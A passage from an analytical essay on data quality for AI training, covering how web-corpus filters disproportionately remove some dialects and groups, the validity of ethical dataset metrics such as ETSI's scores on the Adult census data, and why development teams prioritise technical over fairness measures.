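Gururangan and colleagues then compared the filter with other standards of quality. It gave similar scores to articles from reliable and unreliable news outlets. Its scores for 12,100 essays from an English language exam had a correlation of only 0.12 with the examiners' marks, and depended far more on the essay question. Among Pulitzer Prize-winning books, it gave higher scores to non-fiction than to poetry and plays. The filter therefore selected a style and a range of subjects, but did not reliably select text that was true or well written.

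This evidence counts only partly against Hagendorff. He wants developers to find out whether an editor or reviewer has checked a text, whereas the filter measures whether a text resembles texts that usually have been checked. But nobody can look up the editorial history of billions of pages, so developers who wanted edited text at that scale would probably have to rely on resemblance too.

Some filters screen out bad language instead of selecting for good writing. The web corpus C4 excludes every page that contains a word from a list of obscene or offensive terms. For *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), Dodge, Sap and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the excluded pages into clusters by vocabulary and found that only 31 percent were in largely sexual clusters. Other clusters concerned medicine, science, law or politics. Pages that mentioned a sexual orientation were especially likely to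 be excluded.

Dodge and colleagues also used a program to estimate which variety of English each page was written in. The list removed 42 percent of the pages classified as African American English and 32 percent of those classified as Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2 percent of those classified as White-aligned English.

The direction of the effect in these figures seems right, but its size is doubtful. For *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) ran the same classifier on C4 and asked three native speakers of African American English to check a sample. Even among the pages where the classifier's confidence was highest, the annotators found features of the dialect in only 23 percent. Many of the others were lists of search terms or the names of musicians, so some of what the word list removed was probably not African American English. Nevertheless, all the grammatical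 constructions that a second program searched for, such as "he be driving", became rarer after filtering.

Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024), in *AboutMe*, used what people wrote about themselves instead of guessing their identities. They collected 10.3 million websites with an "about" page, extracted the owners' occupations and locations, and ran ten filters on another page from each site. Removing the lowest-scoring 10 percent of pages with a filter like GPT-3's eliminated 33 percent of home inspectors' pages, while keeping only the top 10 percent retained 38 percent of news correspondents' pages. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations scored slightly lower on all five model-based quality filters.

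Lucy and colleagues had expected the filters to favour pages by organisations, which can afford editors, but almost all of the filters favoured pages by individuals. They also unexpectedly found no significant relationship between a country's scores and its economic output. The clearest geographical effect came from the filters that check whether a page is in English. One of these filters was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page associated with Eastern Asia as a page associated with Northern Europe, partly because pages from Asia more often mix languages.

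### Newer filters

*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes how developers have turned since GPT-3 to filters that are based on language models' ratings or chosen for their benchmark results. A finding about GPT-3's filter may therefore not apply to current filters.

Some filters appear to exclude everyday language even more thoroughly. Deas and colleagues classified 0.03 percent of the documents in a sample of FineWeb as African American English, but only 0.0009 percent of those in FineWeb-Edu, the part selected for educational value, so the selection appears to have reduced the share about thirtyfold. The classifier's errors affect both figures, and if it mistakes lists of rappers for dialect, part of the drop comes from removing junk. But when Deas and colleagues tested 16 filters, most also kept more White Mainstream English than African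 American English, especially in song lyrics and social media posts.

Keeping more pages in African American English would not guarantee a fair picture of the people who speak it. Deas and colleagues report that more than a quarter of the African American English in C4 may be unsuitable for a model to imitate or may reinforce stereotypes. Some of it came from companies' social media accounts. This estimate is rough because the annotators hardly agreed on which texts were stereotypical.

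Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, tested four filters for abusive or sexual text on sentences from a 2024 web crawl. Of the sentences that at least one filter flagged, the word list used for C4 flagged 76.8 percent of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5 percent of those mentioning cisgender people. A list of racist and misogynist slurs flagged a slightly higher share of the sentences mentioning cisgender people. Of the flagged sentences mentioning Central Americans, the C4 list flagged 99.3 percent and HateBERT, a trained classifier, flagged 0.4 percent. The choice of filter can therefore greatly change how much text about a particular group is removed.

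Two linguistics students then read 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5 percent of those that the filters had flagged. The researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the filters disagreed, so this figure does not estimate how often the filters are wrong in general.

Filtering for quality also does little to remove abuse. In *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025), a classifier trained on pages popular on Reddit kept 55 percent of all sentences but 69.3 percent of those that other filters had marked as harmful. In this test, preferring well-written sources made harmful sentences more likely to be kept, although Hagendorff expected such sources to contain less invective.

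All these studies measure what filters exclude. Dodge and colleagues expect models to work less well for the excluded groups, which is plausible, but they did not train models with and without the word list to test this.

### Judging a person, an act or a text

Suppose someone posts an insult on a forum, and a historian later quotes it in a book about bullying. Posting the insult was unkind, though it is weak evidence about the poster's character, since they may usually be kind. Quoting it was a different act, and possibly a valuable one. Filtering with a list of forbidden words would remove both texts. A rule that favours professional authors would keep the book, but it might also keep a newspaper column as cruel as the forum post.

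Hagendorff says that he wants to rank behaviour and traits, not individuals. In the preprint he recommends this wording partly as a "more politically correct" way to describe the practice. But traits belong to people, and the driving example uses sex, age and income rather than how people drive. He starts from the claim that some acts are better than others and concludes that developers should select people. That conclusion is justified only if knowing who acted is the best available way to find good acts.

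Driving data can usually be selected by how people drove rather than by who they are. Suppose a company has 1,000 drives by young men, of which 100 include tailgating, and 1,000 drives by other people, of which 50 do. Excluding the young men would discard 900 safe drives and keep 50 unsafe ones. If the company instead checks the distance to the car in front, which the sensors already record, it can remove all 150 unsafe drives and keep the other 1,850 without knowing anyone's income, mood or sex.

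Developers can select texts directly too. Tice and colleagues got good results with synthetic stories about well-behaved AI. These stories had no human authors whose education or character could have made the difference, so the effect came from the conduct they described. Developers can also pay people to write good answers to difficult questions. These writers know what they are contributing, and developers don't have to analyse their keystrokes.

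Selecting people makes more sense when nobody can easily check the result. A developer without medical training cannot tell whether a label on an X-ray is right, and so relies on the radiologist's qualifications. Fabi and Hagendorff cite this precedent, but it differs from their other examples because the qualification is a direct test of the relevant skill and the radiologist has agreed to do the work. A shopper whose purchases a company classifies as health-conscious has not passed such a test or agreed to such work.

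A filter that judges only acts and texts can still discriminate. C4's word list took no account of who wrote a page, yet it removed some groups' pages far more often than others'. Developers therefore need to check how a filter affects different groups, which requires some information about authors. They can do this on a sample and report only totals, as Gururangan and colleagues did with schools. The same researchers warn that tracking authors' demographic details at scale would be invasive surveillance.

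### The conflict with proportional representation

Any selection by conduct changes the make-up of a dataset unless every group passes at the same rate. If group $k$ makes up a share $p_k$ of the original data and a share $r_k$ of its records passes, its share of the selected data is

$$s_k = \frac{p_k r_k}{\sum_h p_h r_h}.$$

Suppose that half of all drives are by people under 30, and that 40 percent of their drives pass a safety check, compared with 80 percent of everyone else's. Younger drivers then supply $0.2/0.6$, or a third, of the selected data. A developer who selects data this way can't also have a dataset that represents the driving population. Giving extra weight to younger drivers' safe drives would restore the proportions by age, but the dataset would still misrepresent how young people drive, because the selection is meant to exclude unsafe drives.

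Selecting careful drivers makes the training data for a self-driving car less representative of drivers in general, but this is mostly harmless because passengers need a car that drives well. The data must still represent the situations the car will meet, including bad weather, rural roads, wheelchair users, and other drivers who behave badly. Selecting careful drivers could leave out some situations if they avoid driving at night or on ice. It could also leave too few examples of how to recover from a dangerous position, because careful drivers are seldom in one. The developer should therefore be strict about which actions the car copies while including a wide range of scenes for it to recognise.

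When pretraining a language model, the input and the label are much harder to separate because the text serves as both. A page in a dialect teaches the model to understand the dialect and to write it. Removing such pages to make a chatbot more eloquent also makes it less familiar with how some of its users write.

Developers can reduce the conflict by pretraining on a wide range of language and then fine-tuning on a smaller set of answers chosen for their conduct. A tenant who describes a broken boiler in slang should get a correct and polite answer. The model can learn politeness from the chosen answers, but it is unlikely to understand the question well if a filter removed most of the text written in slang from the pretraining data.

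## Whether ethical scores measure what they claim to

OpenAI built GPT-3's filter to find high-quality text, but its scores mostly reflected an article's style and subject. Scores for ethical quality can also reflect something other than what they are meant to measure. Social scientists know this problem well because they often measure things that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence or social class.

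### Constructs and measurements

Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, apply methods from the social sciences to computer systems. They call an abstraction such as socioeconomic status a construct. Operationalising a construct means choosing what to observe and how to turn the observations into a number. Income is one possible measure of socioeconomic status, but it would rank an artist with a large fortune and a small income too low. Construct validity is the degree to which a metric measures what it is meant to measure, and Jacobs and Wallach divide it into seven aspects.

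| Aspect | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Face validity | Do the results look plausible? | A respected teacher scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next |
| Content validity | Does the measure include everything relevant and nothing else? | Income leaves out wealth and education, which also affect socioeconomic status |
| Convergent validity | Does it agree with established measures of the same thing? | A teacher had a low score but excellent reviews from colleagues and parents |
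| Discriminant validity | Does it pick up something else? | The cost of a patient's care partly reflects access to doctors |
| Predictive validity | Does it predict related facts that are not part of the measure? | Black and white patients with similar predicted costs differed in health |
| Hypothesis validity | Does it support well-founded hypotheses about the construct? | A measure of socioeconomic status should show that people of lower status tend to have worse health |
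| Consequential validity | What happens when people use it? | Scores for teachers encouraged some of them to teach to the test |

The examples about patients come from American health programs that select people for extra care. Many of these programs use each patient's predicted future costs to measure need. Black patients had less access to care, so they had cost less than white patients with similar needs. In one program, only 18 percent of the selected patients were Black. Predicting costs more accurately would not have solved the problem.

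Labels can also fail to measure what they claim to. COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, counts a new arrest within two years as reoffending. Researchers often study it with a dataset from one Florida county. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) points out that the labels in that dataset also record arrests, so they depend partly on where and how the police work. An auditor who compared these labels with the arrest records might find them all correct, even if they measured reoffending poorly.

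A score is valid if it measures what it claims to, and reliable if repeated measurements of the same thing agree. A sensor that always reads ten degrees too high is reliable but not valid. A formula gives the same score every time someone applies it to the same file, so repeating the calculation is no evidence that the score is valid.

Fairness is especially hard to measure because people disagree about what it is. Journalists found that COMPAS wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk more often than white defendants. Northpointe, which developed it, replied that Black and white defendants with a high-risk rating were equally likely to reoffend. Both statements can be true. Researchers have proved that a program like COMPAS can't satisfy both standards of fairness if the two groups reoffend at different rates. Jacobs and Wallach argue that this is a dispute about values, and that presenting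 it as a choice between formulas makes it harder for the people affected to take part. "Representativeness" also has several senses, and whether a score for it is valid depends on which one its makers have in mind.

### Claims of diversity

Many researchers describe the datasets they publish as diverse. Zhao, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, examined 135 image and text datasets presented as more diverse in papers published up to September 2022. Only 52.9 percent of the datasets came with an explicit reason for needing diverse data, and 56.3 percent came with details of quality control. About three-quarters of the papers did not discuss the limitations of their collection methods. Of the 21 datasets gathered by sampling the real world, 13 lacked information about where and when the sampling took place and who did it.

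Dataset creators who claim the same kind of diversity may measure it differently. Two datasets were said to include diverse weather, but one distinguished nine kinds and the other three.

The makers of 48.5 percent of the datasets relied on a model's performance as evidence. Zhao and colleagues object that a model can improve by learning shortcuts. In one set of questions about pictures, for example, a program could do well by answering "yes" whenever a question began "Do you see a", without looking at the picture. Conversely, Becker, Oppelt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Metric Hub* that adding rare cases or a more varied group of patients can lower a medical model's average performance while making it more useful in practice.

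Zhao and colleagues also examined SA-1B, a dataset of 11 million images, in detail. Its makers wanted geographical diversity, and inferred each image's country from place names in the caption. This is a reasonable way to measure diversity, but "Georgia" is both a country and an American state, and counting countries does not capture differences within them. Zhao and colleagues suggest comparing the results with other measures, such as whether the objects in the images vary between regions as expected.

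The 135 papers all claimed diversity, so the percentages don't apply to datasets in general. Practice may also have improved since 2022, but *Dataset Diversity Metrics and Impact on Classification Models* (2026) reports that it is still not always clear which definition of diversity a paper uses. It also cites research in which existing metrics failed in simple test cases.

### Eight scores for one census dataset

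ETSI tried out its own metrics on Adult, the census dataset for predicting income. Each record describes a respondent to a 1994 survey by the US Census Bureau, and the label says whether the person earned more than $50,000 a year. Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021), in *Retiring Adult*, found more than 300 papers on fairness that used it. ETSI scored the 32,561 training records as follows:

| Metric | Score | Basis of the score |
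|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 99.1% | 4,262 of 455,854 values are missing |
| Uniqueness | 99.93% | 24 pairs of records are identical |
| Consistency | 100% | No record breaks either of two rules |
| Coverage | 100% | All five race categories appear |
| Label quality | 100% | 153 people with large capital gains have the high-income label |
| Anonymity | $k = 1$ | At least one person has a unique combination of age, race, sex and native country |
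| Confidentiality | 0% | Sensitive columns are readable by anyone |
| Representation bias | 0.36 | 10.9% of women and 30.6% of men have high incomes |

The last three scores use these formulas:

$$R = \frac{1}{k}, \qquad \text{confidentiality} = \frac{N_{\text{protected}}}{N_{\text{sensitive}}}, \qquad \text{DIR} = \frac{P_{\text{protected group}}}{P_{\text{reference group}}}$$

Anonymity here means k-anonymity. Age, race, sex and native country are quasi-identifiers, facts that may identify someone in combination even if none does alone. The metric groups records with the same quasi-identifiers, and $k$ is the size of the smallest group. Someone who knows these facts about a person in that group has a $1/k$ chance of picking the right record. This is the re-identification risk $R$, which is 100 percent for Adult.

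Confidentiality is the share of sensitive records that have all the required protection, such as encryption or masking. The disparate impact ratio (DIR) is the rate of a favourable outcome in a protected group (here women) divided by the rate in a reference group (here men).

Several of the scores measure much less than their names suggest. One of the two consistency rules concerns people under 17, and the Adult dataset contains nobody under 17, so no record could have broken it. The check on label quality covered only 0.5 percent of the records, those whose correct label was most obvious. The respondents reported their own incomes, and *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* notes that people tend to understate their incomes in such surveys.

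A dataset could have scored 100 percent for coverage with only one person in each race category. It could also have done so with no women, because ETSI checked only race. Women supply 33 percent of Adult's records, but none of the eight scores depends on this figure.

The 33 percent is women's share of the records in Adult, which may differ from their share of the people those records represent. Survey organisations weight each record because some records stand for more people than others, and *Diverse Community Data for Benchmarking Data Privacy Algorithms* (2023) repeats the Census Bureau's advice to apply these weights when calculating statistics for the full population.

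Adult's confidentiality score of 0 percent would be alarming for a company's personnel files, but Adult is a dataset published for anyone to use. The score is the same for a leak and a deliberate publication unless someone first states who should have access.

### What the ratio of 0.36 measures

The "representation bias" ratio does not depend on how many women are in the data, although its name suggests that women are missing. Duplicating every woman's record would raise women's share of the records to 49.7 percent, but 10.9 percent of women would still have high incomes, so the ratio would remain 0.36. Deleting the records of 5,951 women with lower incomes would raise the ratio to 0.8 while reducing women's share of the records to 18 percent. In ETSI's illustration of the metric, a program screens 100 job applicants from each of two groups, and the ratio is 0.70 even though the groups are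 the same size.

A ratio of 0.36 could result from a faulty sample or from unequal incomes, but the evidence points mostly to unequal incomes. Ding and colleagues traced Adult to its original survey and rebuilt the dataset with people's actual incomes in place of the two labels. They report that $50,000 was at the 89th percentile of women's incomes in 1994, so about 11 percent of women earned more, which is close to the share in Adult. Both figures probably come from the same survey, which weakens this agreement as evidence.

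Self-reports could also distort the ratio if men and women misreport their incomes differently. Jacobs and Wallach mention a study of dating websites in which men exaggerated their height more often and by more than women did.

A larger and newer dataset doesn't necessarily remove differences between groups. Ding and colleagues trained one model on their reconstruction of the 1994 data and another on about 1.6 million records from 2018. The 1994 model identified 58 percent of White high earners and 46.5 percent of Black high earners. The 2018 model identified 66.5 and 51.7 percent, so the gap was slightly larger. Ding and colleagues attribute this mainly to social inequality that the data accurately reflects.

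The ratio also depends on the threshold for high income. At $1,000, almost everyone would count as a high earner and the ratio would be close to 1. The $50,000 threshold was far above the median income of $26,000. When Ding and colleagues changed it, the differences between groups and the effects of common methods for reducing them changed substantially.

Such a high income cutoff makes models look unusually accurate on women. A simple model classified 92.7 percent of the women correctly, compared with 85 percent of people overall. But labelling every woman low-income would be correct for 89.1 percent of the women in ETSI's count.

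The score also depends on which outcome goes into the formula. In the Adult dataset, 69.4 percent of men and 89.1 percent of women have the low-income label, and dividing the men's share by the women's gives 0.78. Using the high-income label instead, and dividing the women's share by the men's, gives 0.36, which looks much more serious although the data is the same.

ETSI says that people often consider a ratio below 0.8 to be evidence of bias. The figure comes from American employment law. Under their 1978 guidelines on staff selection, federal agencies would generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the most successful group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. This was a rule of thumb for deciding which employers to investigate. The threshold makes sense for the job applicants in ETSI's illustration, because someone chose whom to interview and may have to justify the choice.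 In the Adult dataset, nobody chose the high earners, and the interviewers only recorded what people said.

The ratio is still a useful warning. A bank that chose customers with a model trained on Adult would probably favour men. But collecting more records of women, the obvious remedy for "representation bias", would not change this.

### When improving one score makes another worse

ETSI illustrates k-anonymity with six patients in a health survey, whose ages and postcodes are already in broad categories:

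| Age | Postcode | Patients | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30–39 | 10xx | 3 | Flu, cold, allergy |
| 40–49 | 20xx | 2 | Flu, flu |
| 40–49 | 30xx | 1 | Cold |

The target is $k = 3$, but the smallest group has one patient. Deleting the records in the two small groups would meet the target. It would also remove everyone aged 40 to 49, and the remaining data would still score 100 percent for completeness. The survey's makers could instead merge the postcodes 20xx and 30xx. This would keep all three older patients by putting them in one group, but the data would no longer show which of the two areas had the flu.

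Deleting small groups from larger datasets can remove members of minorities, as can deleting unusual records. A developer who wants to protect minorities may therefore end up with a model that works badly for them.

A larger $k$ does not always protect people either. Both patients aged 40 to 49 with the postcode 20xx have the flu, so anyone who knows that a neighbour is one of them knows the neighbour's condition without having to work out which record is theirs. ETSI adds a seventh patient to raise $k$ to 2, and then puts the chance of identifying a condition in either small group at 50 percent, but for the two flu patients it is still 100 percent. The metric measures how hard it is to find someone's record, which is only part of what people mean by anonymity.

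The value of $k$ also describes only the most exposed people. The Adult dataset would have $k = 1$ whether one person in it were unique or 10,000 were.

Adult contains two real conflicts of this kind. The Census Bureau capped capital gains at $99,999 to keep certain individuals from being recognised, so the largest values are wrong. ETSI lists another column, "fnlwgt", as sensitive because it could in theory help someone trace a person to a small area. According to Ding and colleagues, this column holds the survey weights that make the sample representative of the US population, although they could not match it exactly to any weight in the original survey. Encrypting it would raise the confidentiality score, but users could no longer correct for groups that the survey under-sampled.

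### When nobody knows who belongs to which group

The Adult dataset at least records people's race and sex. For *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand* (2020), Andrus, Spitzer and colleagues interviewed 38 people at 26 organisations, mostly technology companies, about checking their products for bias. Almost all described access to demographic data as a serious obstacle. Companies that collected their own data nearly always had people's age and gender, but data on race was rare outside employment, healthcare and sometimes finance. Most interviewees therefore didn't try to test for racial bias.

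Privacy law was one reason. The GDPR gives extra protection to "special categories" of data, which include race, health and sexual orientation but not age or gender. Few interviewees thought the law banned collecting such data entirely, but their companies generally preferred to avoid the risk. Managers also asked whether a bias check was important enough to justify the intrusion. Outside consultants and companies that sold software to other businesses had even less access. Andrus and colleagues found many interviewees through personal contacts and LinkedIn, so the study is better evidence of what the obstacles are than of how common they are.

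Some companies tried to guess people's race from other data but rarely used the method in practice. One concern was that users who exercised their right to see their data might find the guesses in it. Jacobs and Wallach prefer to let people describe themselves and warn that inferring such attributes is likely to cause harm, even when done with good intentions.

Guessing can also hide the difference that an auditor is looking for. In ETSI's example of job applicants, the program selected 80 of 100 people in the reference group and 56 of 100 in the protected group. Suppose an auditor has to guess who belongs to which group and gets it wrong for 20 percent of the people in each, regardless of whether the program selected them. The measured rates are then

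$$0.8 \times 80\% + 0.2 \times 56\% = 75.2\% \quad\text{and}\quad 0.8 \times 56\% + 0.2 \times 80\% = 60.8\%.$$

The ratio rises from 0.70 to 0.81, so the program passes the four-fifths test without treating anyone differently. If the rate of wrong guesses differs between successful and unsuccessful applicants, the ratio can rise or fall.

A dataset can seem to record an attribute when it doesn't. In the German credit dataset, one column combines sex with marital status, and the same code is used for single men and for women who were married, divorced or separated. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* explains that the borrowers' sex can't be recovered from this column, yet researchers kept using it to infer sex for years after a corrected description appeared. The original description also reversed the codes for foreign workers, so more than 95 percent of the borrowers appeared to be foreign.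 The Simpson index would not reveal this mistake, because it depends on the sizes of the groups, not on their labels.

EU law makes an exception to its restrictions on sensitive data for people who check AI systems for bias. The AI Act originally limited this exception to companies that provide high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring. A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, added a broader exception in a new Article 4a. The law firm DLA Piper explains that providers of high-risk systems may process sensitive data only as far as is strictly necessary, and only if they cannot check for bias effectively with other data, including synthetic or anonymised data.

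According to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, the amendment extends the exception to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to providers and users of other AI systems and models. They may process such data when necessary to detect and correct biases likely to endanger health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. The law firm Cuatrecasas, in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, stresses that such processing is meant to be exceptional.

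The change is controversial. While it was still a proposal, the EU's data protection authorities supported the aim of solving practical problems but warned against lowering the protection of personal data, Mondaq reported. The digital rights network EDRi says in *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that the final text weakens or complicates the safeguards on special categories of personal data. The European Disability Forum (EDF) also calls the change problematic in a 2026 briefing. A bias check may reveal that a system fails disabled people, but it may also require a company to hold data about their health.

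The exception permits companies to process sensitive data, but a company that has never asked about its customers' sexuality would still have to ask. People who fear discrimination may be the least willing to answer, and the results would then describe only those who felt safe enough to reply.

### Measuring a billion documents

Nobody can read every page in a web corpus, so auditors use random samples or classifiers. Sampling error is fairly easy to deal with. If an auditor reads 10,000 random documents and finds that 100 are abusive, the estimate for the whole corpus is 1 percent, with a margin of error of about 0.2 percentage points. The margin is almost the same for a corpus of a million documents as for one of a billion.

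But in a collection of a billion documents, a margin of 0.2 percentage points still amounts to two million documents. Small groups are harder to measure. If one document in 10,000 is in a particular minority language, a sample of 10,000 has a 37 percent chance of containing none.

A classifier can process the whole corpus, which eliminates sampling error but introduces errors of its own. *Neither Valid nor Reliable* (2025), which is about using language models to judge text, distinguishes random errors, which reduce reliability, from systematic ones, which reduce validity. Processing more documents averages out random errors but not systematic ones. Suppose that a share $\pi$ of the documents is abusive, and that the classifier correctly flags a share $s$ of these and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the rest. The share of all documents that it flags is then

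$$m = s\pi + f(1 - \pi).$$

A good classifier might catch 90 percent of abusive documents and wrongly flag only 1 percent of harmless ones. If 0.1 percent of the corpus is abusive, it flags 1.09 percent of the documents, about eleven times the true share, and only one in twelve flagged documents is abusive.

An auditor who knows the error rates can correct for this by solving the equation for $\pi$:

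$$\pi = \frac{m - f}{s - f}.$$

But the correction is very sensitive to errors in $f$. If the auditor thinks the classifier wrongly flags 0.9 percent of harmless documents when the true figure is 1 percent, the estimate of $\pi$ more than doubles, from 0.1 to 0.21 percent. Measuring $f$ to within a tenth of a percentage point would require people to check about 38,000 harmless documents.

Comparisons between groups are even less reliable. Suppose that 0.1 percent of the pages in each of two dialects are abusive, but the classifier wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless pages in one and 3 percent in the other. The second dialect will appear to have nearly three times as much abuse. An auditor therefore needs a separate error rate for each dialect, and someone who knows the dialect well enough to check the labels.

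### One overall score

Managers and regulators may want a single number for each dataset. ETSI doesn't calculate one for Adult, but if we count the anonymity score as 0 percent and the disparate impact ratio as 36 percent, the eight scores average 67 percent. A dataset that scored 67 percent on every metric would have the same average but very different problems, including a third of its values missing.

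The weights can affect the average score as much as the data does. ETSI recommends giving high weights to representation bias, anonymity and fairness when the data is about people, but does not specify how high. Tripling the weights of anonymity, confidentiality and the disparate impact ratio would lower the Adult dataset's average to 43 percent. A company that published only the average could choose weights that produced a favourable score.

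Becker and colleagues take a different approach to medical data. They collected 60 metrics for the METRIC-framework, which originally had no formulas. The metrics cover the 14 of its 26 dimensions that can be assessed mostly with numbers. They say calculating all 60 for every dataset would be neither efficient nor informative, so they provide questions for choosing metrics that suit a particular use and ask developers to record their reasons. To measure variety, their method compares the dataset with the expected make-up of the target population, which would at least take women's share of the records into account.

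The researchers also tested the metrics on a collection of heart recordings and on versions of it with deliberate changes to the balance of men and women, the recording devices or the diagnoses. Anyone who invents a metric can test it this way. For example, adding a copy of every woman's record to the Adult dataset should change a measure of women's representation, but it doesn't change the disparate impact ratio.

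## Why development teams put technical measures first

A valid measure of ethical quality is useful only if developers apply it. To find out what developers do, Wang, Irion and colleagues surveyed people who build machine learning systems in the EU (*Machine Learning Practitioners' Views on Data Quality*, 2026). Recruitment began in November 2024, and 185 people from 24 countries completed the survey.

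Respondents could choose several activities from a list. The most common were filling in missing values (66 percent), aligning the data with the project's goals (54 percent) and verifying the data's accuracy (50 percent). Fewer chose ensuring fair representation of groups or using privacy-enhancing technologies, such as anonymisation. When asked about the stages of a project, respondents mentioned relevance 86 times and fairness 23 times for data collection. For data processing, they mentioned completeness 114 times and fairness 34 times.

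The most common motive for dealing with data problems, chosen by 68 percent, was their effect on the model's performance. The list of activities doesn't show how many teams check consent, because the researchers based it on nine dimensions of quality that don't include consent.

These percentages are more reliable as a rough ranking than as estimates for the whole industry. Wang and colleagues used snowball sampling: they sent the survey to contacts at more than 50 organisations and encouraged them to forward it. They also posted it in online communities. Nobody knows how many people saw the survey, and those who answered probably care more about data quality than those who didn't. Almost 30 percent of respondents worked for organisations with more than 1,000 employees. The researchers give a range of 59 to 72 percent for the share who fill in missing values, but this range accounts only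 for chance and not for how the survey spread.

### More fairness work, more reported bias

Respondents who worked on fair representation were also more likely to report biased data as an unsolved problem, with a correlation of about 0.58. The correlation between using privacy-enhancing technologies and reporting privacy problems was 0.53. Wang and colleagues think current techniques are often insufficient to solve these problems fully, but they don't conclude that the techniques are useless or make matters worse.

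The correlation would also arise if the measures simply made people notice bias. Suppose that 100 teams all have equally biased data. Forty check how well groups are represented, and 30 of these find the bias. Of the other 60, only ten notice it. The correlation between checking and reporting bias is then

$$r = \frac{30 \times 50 - 10 \times 10}{\sqrt{40 \times 60 \times 40 \times 60}} = \frac{1400}{2400} \approx 0.58,$$

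although every team has the same problem. Teams may also start such work because they already know that their data is biased. A survey taken at one time can't distinguish these explanations. A manager who judged teams by how few bias problems they reported would therefore reward the ones that never looked.

### Six explanations

Indifference is probably not the main reason teams give ethical measures low priority. When asked which features they wanted in future tools, 69 respondents chose automated data validation, 68 chose help with regulatory compliance, and 51 chose bias detection.

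Part of the problem is that data work of every kind has low status. Sambasivan and colleagues titled their 2021 study of high-stakes AI *"Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work"*. *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems* (Gopinath, Bosch and Holmström Olsson, 2026) summarises the study as finding that undervalued data work leads to later failures, which the study calls "data cascades". In *Detective Work We Shouldn't Have to Do* (Wang and Groth, 2026), practitioners in the EU described data quality work as necessary but largely invisible, and said that performance reviews rarely recognised it. Low status explains why teams have little time for data, but not why they spend most of that time on technical measures, because it affects the correction of wrong values as much as the search for missing groups.

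The best-supported explanation is that technical fixes improve a model's performance score, while fairness work may not. Missing values lower the score, for example, so teams can see the benefit of filling them in. Several of the 14 people Wang and Groth interviewed said that fairness work can reduce accuracy for the population as a whole. One engineer described wanting to fix a model's poor results for some groups and having to negotiate with the business, which still wanted the model live. In the survey, work on fair representation had a correlation of 0.43 with concern about regulatory compliance, but only 0.21 with the aim of improving the product. Teams that do this work seem to do it more because of rules than to improve the product.

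Another explanation is that fairness has no agreed definition. Interviewees said that fairness fixes rarely had clear acceptance criteria, so a team could not tell when it had finished. Lawyers and engineers also understand some words differently. To a lawyer, accuracy means that a person's record is correct, whereas an engineer may look at statistical patterns in the transformed data. But technical quality has no agreed definition either. Gopinath and colleagues cite interviews with ten dataset practitioners at one organisation who considered quality a priority but had no shared idea of what it was. The lack of a definition therefore matters mainly in combination with the first explanation. Engineers who disagree about a technical filter can train two models and compare their scores, but this won't settle which groups are owed fair treatment in a dataset.

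**Missing provenance.** Lack of documentation was the second most common unsolved problem in the survey, at 41 percent. One interviewee said that reconstructing a dataset's full history would mean chasing "five different teams and seven different tools". Missing documentation is a strong explanation for the neglect of consent and licences, because a developer can't check terms that nobody kept. It is a weaker explanation for the neglect of representation, because a team can often measure representation without knowing where the records came from, if it knows which group each person belongs to.

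Cost alone does not fully explain why development teams put technical measures first. Ethical measures can be expensive. A practitioner in finance described spending weeks each year on a 200-page compliance report. Better results for a neglected group may require new data, and removing one person's influence from a model may require retraining it. But technical work is expensive too. Wang and colleagues cite estimates that practitioners spend 40 to 60 percent of their time cleaning and preparing data. Companies evidently pay for data work when they expect a return.

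In one company, the data team and the legal department each thought the other was overseeing the data team's procedures. Gopinath and colleagues, who interviewed 16 practitioners between April and June 2026, found a similar gap among engineers. Each team looked after its own source, model or check, but no one was responsible for the whole chain.

The survey also supports this explanation. Among respondents whose teams process personal data, 57 percent were familiar with consent management, but only 40 percent of those then asked felt responsible for it. People who worked with legal teams were familiar with an average of 3.8 aspects of data protection, compared with 1.9 for those who did not. They may have learned this from the lawyers or from staff training, since large companies and strictly regulated industries have both more lawyers and more reason to train their staff.

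A memo saying that a dataset contains unlicensed photographs could later be used as evidence against the company, so a team might prefer not to look for such problems or not to record them. This explanation is plausible, but the interviews and the survey provide no direct evidence for it. An interviewee at a small company said that fear of large fines made everyone extra careful, and audits give teams a reason to keep records. However, people who avoid written records are unlikely to tell a researcher that they do.

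There is better evidence for a different risk, which is that writing problems down can endanger the people in the records rather than the company that keeps them. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) reports an audit of document collections that include the Social Security numbers and home addresses of tobacco companies' employees and job applicants. The documents became public through lawsuits to which these people were not parties. The researchers had to describe where the sensitive data was to justify removing it, but their description could also lead a malicious reader to the originals, which are still available.

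The interview studies are better at showing how these obstacles arise than how common they are. Both research teams found interviewees through professional networks, and most of those in the 2026 study worked on cars or telecommunications. Wang also led the survey, so it is not fully independent confirmation of the 14 interviews.

### Documentation as a substitute

Since ethical quality is difficult to score, developers often describe it instead. The best-known format is the datasheet, which Gebru and colleagues proposed as a list of questions for the makers of a dataset to answer. According to *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025), the questions cover why the makers created the dataset, what it contains and how they collected it. For data about people, they also cover whether those people knew about the collection, consented to it and can revoke their consent,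 and whether anyone has analysed the possible impact.

A data card, or dataset card, is a shorter document that usually appears on the dataset's download page. Hugging Face, a large site for sharing models and datasets, suggests five sections: description, structure, creation, considerations for use, and additional information. The section on considerations for use covers social impact, biases and other limitations.

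*Croissant* (2024) introduced a format of the same name that puts such information into named fields that software can read. A search program could then find every speech dataset with a particular licence, or a pipeline could reject any dataset whose licence field is empty. An extension for responsible AI adds fields for matters such as annotation, biases and sensitive information. NeurIPS, the machine learning conference, required this extension for all datasets submitted in 2026.

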